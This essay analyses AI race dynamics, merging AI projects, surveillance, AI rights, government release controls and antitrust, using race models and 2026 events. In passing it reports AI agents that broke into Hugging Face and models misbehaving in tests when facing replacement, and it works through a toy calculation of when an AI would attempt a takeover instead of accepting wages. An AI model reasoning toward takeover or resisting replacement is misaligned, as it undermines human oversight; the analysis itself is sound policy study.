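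Amodei makes a related argument in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices for safety, he cites its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Among other complaints, Calvin objects that Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, a change Amodei defends as necessary flexibility.

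Amodei's argument supports being one of the leaders in a competitive industry, not dominating it, because a company can't raise its rivals' standards if it has no rivals. He also writes that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism "basically every day", and dominance could make such criticism less effective.

Some more invented numbers show how the advantage of extra time compares with the cost of weaker oversight. Suppose that when several developers compete, there is a 20% chance that one of them builds a dangerously misaligned system, and a 70% chance that independent critics find the fault and get it fixed in time. That leaves a 6% chance of an uncorrected fault. A dominant developer takes more care and halves the chance of building such a system to 10%:

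| Chance that critics get the fault fixed | Risk that remains with a dominant developer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 40% | 6% |
| 20% | 8% |

When oversight is equally good, the dominant developer is twice as safe as the competing ones. If its chance of correction falls to 40%, it is only as safe as they are, and below 40% it is more dangerous even though it is more careful.

The answer depends partly on how much of its lead the developer uses for safety work, and partly on whether people it doesn't control can find out about a fault and make it act. Good intentions help with the safety work but can't guarantee this outside check. They also may not last, since a careful chief executive can retire, and a dominant company's next leader would inherit the same power with fewer people able to object. However, critics are not much use if every developer is too rushed to fix the faults they find.

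Anthropic's redactions suggest a way to learn which effect is stronger. If a company withholds evidence mainly because it fears rivals, it should let evaluators publish more as its lead grows. If it lets them publish less, or finds new reasons for the same redactions, outsiders would have to trust that the lead was providing the extra safety it is supposed to provide.

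## Do races crowd out caution and moral concern?

A developer whose rivals are only weeks behind may be too afraid of losing to stop and investigate a suspicious test result, even if its staff are worried. A race can also reduce overall caution without changing anybody's behaviour, because careless companies may grow faster until careful ones have little influence left.

### How fear of losing lowers safety

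*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how far competition could reduce safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

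Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The result depends on the number of teams (n) and on two other quantities:

- µ is the highest capability a team can have. When µ is large, skill decides most races. When it is small, even a weak team can win by taking risks.
- e, or "enmity", is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

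In a race with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams start out completely safe, each with an even chance of winning. Neither knows its own or its rival's capability. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. The lower safety adds a one-point risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the overall risk rises by about half a point. The gain is larger than the added risk, so both teams cut safety.

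As safety falls, winning becomes less attractive because it more often ends in disaster. At a safety level of 50%, a team that cut safety by another point would gain half a point from being more likely to win and lose half a point from being more likely to cause a disaster, so both teams stop there. Each still wins half the time, as it did when both were careful, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

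For any number of teams that don't know their capabilities, the safety level at which nobody gains by changing course is:

safety = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
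| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, less hostile (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, skill matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it worries less about what would happen if it won. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

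The most surprising result is that the danger also grows when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by taking more risks. A leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own safety precautions to stay ahead, and can be more careful only if its lead is wide.

The 50% figure is not a forecast, because halving the hostility or doubling the importance of skill reduces it to zero, and nobody has measured either quantity for real AI companies. The result also depends on assuming that cutting safety always makes a team faster, that the first powerful AI determines the outcome, and that no government interferes. If a small accident could slow a careless team, or make the others more careful before the race ended, the model would overestimate the danger.

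An intelligence explosion could push the result in either direction. If a short lead could grow into lasting dominance, losing would look worse, which would raise e. But the leading team would have better AI researchers, so its lead might soon become too wide for rivals to close by taking risks.

### How careless companies gain ground

In the model, the less careful of two equally capable teams wins. This would be true even if neither team adjusted its level of safety in response to the other. Competition can therefore select for carelessness among companies whose attitudes to safety are fixed.

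Suppose, to use invented numbers, that careful companies make up half of an industry and grow by 50% a year, while careless ones make up the other half and double every year. After five years the careless companies make up 81% of the industry, so the average level of caution has fallen a long way even though no company has changed its policy.

The shift depends on how much the companies grow, not on how long that growth takes. If an intelligence explosion let the careless companies double every three months and sped up the careful ones by the same factor, the same shift would take 15 months.

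Selection also limits what persuasion can achieve. Convincing one chief executive to take more care may only shrink that company's market share. Similar pressure can operate inside a company if managers promote people who release products quickly and people who raise objections leave.

Ethical restraint can lose ground in the same way. In 1999 Britain banned sow stalls, metal cages too narrow for a pregnant pig to turn round in, while most other European countries still allowed them. Over the next decade the British breeding herd shrank by more than a third, and Britain imported a lot of pork from farms that used the stalls. A strong pound and outbreaks of disease also hurt British farmers, so the ban explains only part of the decline. But production still shifted towards farmers who treated pigs worse, and this could happen without anyone caring less about pigs.

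Races could also crowd out concern for AI systems that might have moral status. A company that thought its systems might suffer could avoid certain training methods, let the systems refuse some tasks or run fewer copies of them. Each measure would slow the company down or cost it money, and some might conflict with safety. A rival that had decided its systems felt nothing would avoid these drawbacks.

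The race model shows how concern for AI systems might disappear from a company's decisions even if its staff sincerely felt it. Take the same two teams, but let "safety" now mean how well a team treats its AI systems. Suppose a win is worth 1 to a team that treats its systems well and 0.5 to a team that treats them badly, and a loss is worth nothing. If both teams start by treating their systems badly, a team that improves its treatment by one percentage point lowers its chance of winning by about one point, which reduces its expected payoff by about 0.005. The improvement also makes a win worth 0.005 more, but the team wins only about half the time, so this adds only about 0.0025 to its expected payoff. Neither team therefore improves its treatment, even though both would value a win twice as much if they treated their systems well.

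Races may crowd out moral concern more easily than safety, because an unsafe system may eventually harm a customer or embarrass its maker, while a mistreated one could work perfectly. Markets can reward decent treatment, as when some shoppers pay more for free-range eggs. But those shoppers have a label to go by and little doubt that hens can suffer, whereas nobody could write a reliable label for AI systems today.

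All of this is a prediction from theory. Treating AI systems well might cost very little, in which case competition would do little to discourage it. If it costs a lot, the outcome could matter for a long time, because the winning company may also decide how the world treats digital minds afterwards.

### One race, three dangers

States have more to fear from losing a race than companies do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work, before China does. The proposal assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They then point out that, if the assumptions are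 true, the race is extremely dangerous for the country that starts it:

- Great-power war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it is too late. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Better security would not remove the danger. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, an attack becomes more tempting.
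- Loss of control. Only very fast progress could put one country so far ahead, and fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the result. The race also draws researchers and money away from that work. And a system able to defeat any army would be about the worst thing to lose control of.
- Concentrated power. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over courts, legislators and citizens at home as over foreign armies. Because the project would be hurried and secret, the public would have no say in how it was run.

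Katzke and Futerman describe these as three successive barriers that a country must get past to win. If it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, given that it had passed the ones before, it would have a 51% chance of getting past all three. A government that considered only the loss of control would think its chances were much better.

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Moving the whole project to a single guarded site makes theft harder, but it also gives an attacker a single target and probably makes the project harder for a legislature to supervise.

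Advocates of racing often reply that the race will happen anyway because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

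With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the country would need to be more than 50% sure. If racing alone were worth 12, it would race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

The argument depends on how much harm leaders expect from winning. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will race. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5% would reverse the decision.

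Any such agreement would need inspections, and the race model suggests that information about rivals can be dangerous. Inspectors only need to learn whether a forbidden project exists, but they may learn much more. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that other countries could already see.

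Their argument covers only a race for decisive military advantage. Governments might also race for economic growth, without believing that anyone could disable a nuclear arsenal. Rivals would then have much less reason to start a war, although companies might still cut corners.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed that July, says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down.

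In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic and its rivals should improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what more capable misaligned systems might do. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, partly because of antitrust law.

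On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own by postponing pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage from his announcement.

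This is evidence against the simplest account of racing, in which nobody ever gives up any time. It fits better with the more detailed model, in which the leader is careful in proportion to its lead when everyone can see how capable everyone else is. Amodei similarly judged the delay by comparing it with the gap between companies.

Anthropic's six-week delay will do little to postpone dangerous AI, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's modelling gives a median postponement of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay can still be useful if Anthropic uses it to make its next model safer and harder to steal by January.

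Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate on the AI Futures Project's model. Even long waits would cause limited delay, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A cap on the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable would slow progress more, according to Larsen and Dean (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

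| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for improving AI, from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

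These estimates concern different milestones, and they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent. The difference between days and a year is still too large to ignore. A company acting alone may dare to do much less than would help, which is roughly what the people who signed the July statement feared.

### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Fear of China is one of the main arguments against a longer delay. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States can probably delay longer without losing its lead, because its main advantage is in computing power. US research is only a few months ahead of China's, but the US has about nine times as much computing power for AI.

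More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, although doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally good. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security.

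The remaining advantage would be large. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and puts half of it into research. If the United States has nine units and also puts half a unit into research to keep up, it has 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the military, 17 times China's 0.5.

Rushing can also slow a developer down. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company also notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its AI agents. If carelessness caused those setbacks, cutting corners slowed OpenAI down, contrary to the race model's assumption. But the setbacks don't prove that OpenAI would have been faster with more care, since nobody knows how much time its shortcuts saved.

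A slower American pace might slow China as well. Chinese companies learn from American models, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown would leave these companies with less advanced models to copy or steal.

Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might combine its companies' computing power when the United States couldn't, or export controls on advanced chips might stop working. These problems would be much worse together. Suppose each country has three equal companies, and the Americans have nine times as much computing power in total. Each American company would still have three times as much as any Chinese rival if the Chinese companies merged, or if they stayed separate but obtained three times as many chips. If both happened, the merged Chinese company would have as much as each American company.

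Most of Parrack's reasoning would still hold under Dan Wang's estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), which put the advantage at about seven to one and the American lead at six to nine months. Yet Wang wants Americans to use these advantages to pull further ahead, so people who accept the same numbers can still disagree about whether to extend a lead or give some of it up.

### The talks between the United States and China

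Talks between the United States and China have not slowed the race so far. Officials from the two countries discussed AI in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue and notes that President Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

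Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen in November. He rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

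An incident channel could keep countries from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, which would make war less likely. Keeping humans involved in military decisions might also make war less likely, if anyone could verify it. But even with both measures, a country still couldn't know whether its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think that information would end the race. The measures also don't address the concentration of power within a country.

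America's lead over China in AI would let the United States slow down safely, but it may also be an obstacle to a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place.

### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial races to the bottom are very real but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against them. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

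Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. But the race model leaves out the effect he describes. If skilled researchers prefer to work for careful companies, caution can make a team more capable, and the most careful team may win. Amodei also admits that a company speeds up the whole field by staying ahead to set an example.

Having several competing developers also spreads power more widely than having one, and each has a reason to point out the others' failures. Companies can learn from a failure at one of their competitors before they make the same mistake. After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei urged all frontier companies to act as if it had happened to them.

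The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can both contribute to carelessness and, with regulators' help, punish it. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus that airlines were already ordering. A US congressional investigation later found that the pressure to compete had contributed to poor safety decisions. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model only after these crashes, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost billions of dollars.

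Punishing a careless company late still protects future passengers. It would help much less in an intelligence explosion if the first serious accident were an AI takeover, or if the careless company had already won the race by the time anyone found the fault. Smaller accidents could provide a warning if they came early enough and companies could stop to learn from them without falling too far behind.

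Markets also reward only the kinds of care that people can see. Customers notice when an AI agent deletes their files, so companies have commercial reasons to prevent it. But customers can't see hidden misalignment or tell whether a model suffers. A company could therefore win customers with a reputation for safety while spending less on preventing either problem.

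## When does solving one problem make another worse?

Less competition would give companies more time to look for dangers that customers can't see, but it would also leave fewer rivals able to expose an abuse of power. If merging the leading AI projects cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 7% but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 8%, the chance of one or the other would rise from 13% to 15%, assuming they can't both happen. An official responsible only for preventing takeover would still call the merger a success.

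### Merging Western AI projects

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar compare having one project with having several. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can. Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, but they are more certain that nobody should be confident either way.

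Merging Western AI companies into a single project would end the race between them, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because regulation could restrain that race without a merger and teams inside the project might still compete. A merger would also end any competition between companies to be the safest, which would remove one reason for them to publish safety research.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A government that had justified the merger as the way to beat China would also find it politically awkward to pause, however large its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an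 AI Race* (2026) argues that a fiercer race would probably bring more secrecy. That would make it harder to debate the dangers in public.

Merging AI projects into one would leave fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But the combined project would be a more tempting target, and if it were very large, it would have more employees who could leak and more buildings to guard. Davidson and Hadshar expect that stealing a model would become harder, but that China would have a stronger motive to steal one. A merger might therefore do more to keep advanced AI from terrorists than from China.

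Merging rival AI projects into one would probably concentrate power and make an AI-enabled coup easier. No rival could expose the merged project's wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models. It would also become more entangled with the government, because a president may have time to supervise one project closely but not five.

The conclusion depends heavily on how likely an AI takeover is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and they haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone who thought the risk was 50%, and that a merger would halve it, could reasonably accept a much higher risk of dictatorship.

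### How many projects would be best?

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article objected that every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system, even if nobody is racing. The objection assumes that attack is easier than defence, so that one bad system could do terrible harm in a world full of good ones.

Davidson replied that one responsible company might instead make the others safe. It could work out how to align AI and share the method, or publish experimental results alarming enough to make everyone more careful. The commenter doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets.

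The same arithmetic can support either side. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system and a 40% chance of a safety breakthrough that helps everybody:

| Projects | Chance of at least one catastrophic system | Chance of at least one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 95.3% |

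A second project adds 24 points to the chance of a breakthrough and about 5 to the chance of a catastrophe. A sixth adds only about 3 points to the chance of a breakthrough and 4 to the chance of a catastrophe. Real companies hire from the same universities and use similar methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the number of projects would matter less than it does here. Whether a breakthrough could make up for a catastrophic system also depends on what AI can do. Davidson expects good projects to have more influence than bad ones for the next few years, but thinks this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

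Another comment applied similar reasoning to theft. If hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33% chance against each of three because they must divide their efforts, they have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three. Their chance against each would have to fall to about 21% for three projects to be as safe as one. Someone answered in the same discussion that security only has to be good enough, and that the US government could probably provide very strong security for two to five projects.

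In a later exchange, Davidson was more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. This seems about right to me on the evidence so far. A second project introduces the first independent rival, which is the biggest single gain in oversight, and a government could supervise two projects far more easily than six.

### Could a merged project share its power?

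The details of a merger could matter more than the decision to merge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless merger could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting a central project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. The project would then have to license models nearly as good as its best to several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Rules could also bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media.

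Rules that require a monopoly to share its models are weaker than competition. A company with rivals sells its models because it would otherwise lose money. A monopoly would share them only because of the rules, which it could ignore if it were powerful enough.

A government can own several laboratories without merging them. In 1952 the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and each has reviewed the other's work. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially. If the government kept them separate, as it did Livermore and Los Alamos, they could still check each other, although both would answer to the same president.

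Bringing in other countries would partly solve that last problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies and companies, while admitting that it would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four projects to one. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively favours a project founded by nine democracies, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but releasing a model or changing its basic aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and at least six would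 have to agree to unlock it.

This is a better safeguard than a promise, because the United States would have to defeat physical and technical barriers, as well as ignore a treaty, to break the agreement. But the other founders would still have to notice the betrayal in time and dare to shut the system down, and they might have only a brief chance to do so. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. It recommends a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, though a project with that much power might refuse to renegotiate.

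### Surveillance that stops weapons and strengthens rulers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make at home. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and stopping 99% of them would leave 80. Bostrom argues that if humanity ever invents something that destructive and that easy to make, only very effective policing and global cooperation could prevent devastation. To show what that might require, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI looks for suspicious behaviour. He puts the cost at roughly under 1% of world output. He doesn't recommend building such a system today, and acknowledges that a despot could abuse it.

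There is already evidence that surveillance helps rulers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after political unrest, and that these purchases then reduced protest. A system that watched everyone could suppress protest far more effectively, and a dictator could also exploit its mistakes. If it covered a billion people and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, the police would have an excuse to question 100,000 innocent people.

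Measures against other disasters could therefore help to bring about a lasting tyranny, as the economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He guessed that the chance of a world totalitarian government lasting a thousand years was 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and 25% if a single world government emerged. His guesses illustrate how measures to stop homemade weapons might carry a risk comparable to that of the weapons themselves. David Manheim makes a different criticism in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020). He argues that complexity alone could make civilisation break down, which surveillance cameras would do little to prevent.

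MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that surveillance could also catch people plotting a coup. Surveillance would be much less useful for this if the plotters controlled it.

Some kinds of monitoring give rulers less information to abuse. Checking orders for synthetic DNA reveals little about anybody's politics. A sniffer dog at an airport detects explosives without reading the passengers' letters, and AI inspectors could similarly report only a specific violation and delete everything else. However, AI inspectors would be easier to repurpose than dogs. A government could update them in minutes to look for dissent, so several independent bodies would need to control the updates. Germ-killing lights and protective equipment make a pathogen less dangerous without monitoring anyone.

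### Rights for AI systems

Giving AI systems rights could prevent terrible mistreatment if their welfare matters, and might also make them less likely to rebel. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that systems able to own property, make contracts and pursue their aims openly would have less reason to deceive people or seize power. But the same rights would give misaligned systems more resources. Giving AI systems the vote would be riskier still, since "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

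Protecting AI welfare could also hinder safety research. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims conclude that the tension is moderately strong. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, alter their values and shut them down, all of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to humans. Deception is particularly difficult because researchers may have to mislead a model to learn how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and a right not to be deceived would rule out such experiments.

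MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them, according to the summary of an interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. A simple model shows why the attitude to risk matters. Suppose an AI can accept a guaranteed wage of 10 units or attempt a takeover that has a 5% chance of yielding 1,000 units and otherwise yields nothing:

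- An AI that cares only about the average result will attempt the takeover, which is worth 50 units on average.
- A cautious AI might value resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less. The wage is then worth about 3.2 and the takeover only about 1.6, so it accepts the wage.
- If the cautious AI saves its wages and uses them to raise its chance of success to 15%, the takeover is worth about 4.7, and it rebels.

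Paying an AI can give it a reason not to rebel, but also the means to do so. Limiting how much computing power it could buy would preserve more of the benefit. The contracts also have to be credible, because an AI that expects humans to take back its wages gains nothing by cooperating. The scheme still depends on developers making the AI cautious, which may be easier than giving it exactly the right values.

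Some measures serve both AI welfare and safety. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One reason was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Keeping the weights costs little and gives a model less reason to resist replacement, and people can still switch the model off.

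In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts research, so it should hardly affect safety tests. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, calls the broader idea of protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

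That is a good argument for caution about what developers tell models during training, but a weaker one for letting users torment them. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each resists shutdown.

### Government control over model releases

Governments can stop companies from releasing models that would help people make weapons or attack hospitals, and they have secret intelligence about such threats. But a government that decides which models the public may use also gains power over the companies and everyone who depends on AI for information or work.

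In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned 19 days later. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes this as a licensing system in practice.

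The government and Anthropic had already clashed in February. jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change the company's terms of service, then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This doesn't prove that the June action was retaliation. But outsiders can't easily tell whether officials were blocking a dangerous model in good faith or punishing a critic, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

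Congress has done little to define these powers. The president's AI task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Leaving the decisions to companies would also keep control in few hands. OpenAI's rules require stronger controls when a model passes certain danger thresholds, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such rules make company and state control much more alike. An important difference is that a customer refused by one company can still try another, while a company refused by the government has no alternative.

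A law could reduce the conflict by naming the dangers that justify blocking a model, setting a deadline for the decision and requiring written reasons. Details useful to weapon-makers could stay secret, and a judge with security clearance could hear appeals. The United States has had a secret court for intelligence surveillance since 1978, but that court has refused very few requests and usually hears only the government's side. A court for AI models would work better if the developer could argue its case too.

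### Competition law and joint slowdowns

Competition law protects against concentrated power by stopping rivals from agreeing to fix prices or hold back products. It may also stop them from agreeing to slow down for safety. A company can still legally delay its own model, as Anthropic did.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

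The companies have some reason to worry about a real agreement. An association of American engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in 1978 and rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

Antitrust regulators also have good reason to be suspicious of competitors cooperating on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without a trial. AI companies could similarly use safety talks to agree to spend less on safety, or to keep out a new competitor. Protecting large companies from competition might not help the country either. The AI Now Institute argues that promoting national monopolies has not reliably made countries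 more competitive.

Governments can ease this conflict better than companies can through private promises. Legislators could require every company to slow down, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Federal officials used this power during Covid to coordinate medical supplies. An agreement between AI companies could cover only a pause or a safety test, expire on a set date, and require antitrust officials to attend the meetings.

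Most of the competition experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing safety research, but an agreement to stop training larger models would need firmer protection because it would restrict what the companies compete on.

### Visible and hidden safety problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the computer scientist Wei Dai argues that solving some safety problems could leave less time to solve others. Company leaders and officials understand some problems, such as a chatbot that explains how to make poison, well enough to hold back an AI system until researchers solve them. They may overlook others, such as AI advisers that slowly distort their users' moral judgement. Solving only the problems they recognise could lead a company to release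 the system sooner, with the others still in it.

If the visible problems take four years to solve and the hidden ones take six, a company that waits only for the visible ones releases its system two years too early. If extra funding solves the visible problems in two years, the company releases it four years too early. But if the company was going to release the system in the third year regardless, the same funding removes a danger without making the release earlier.

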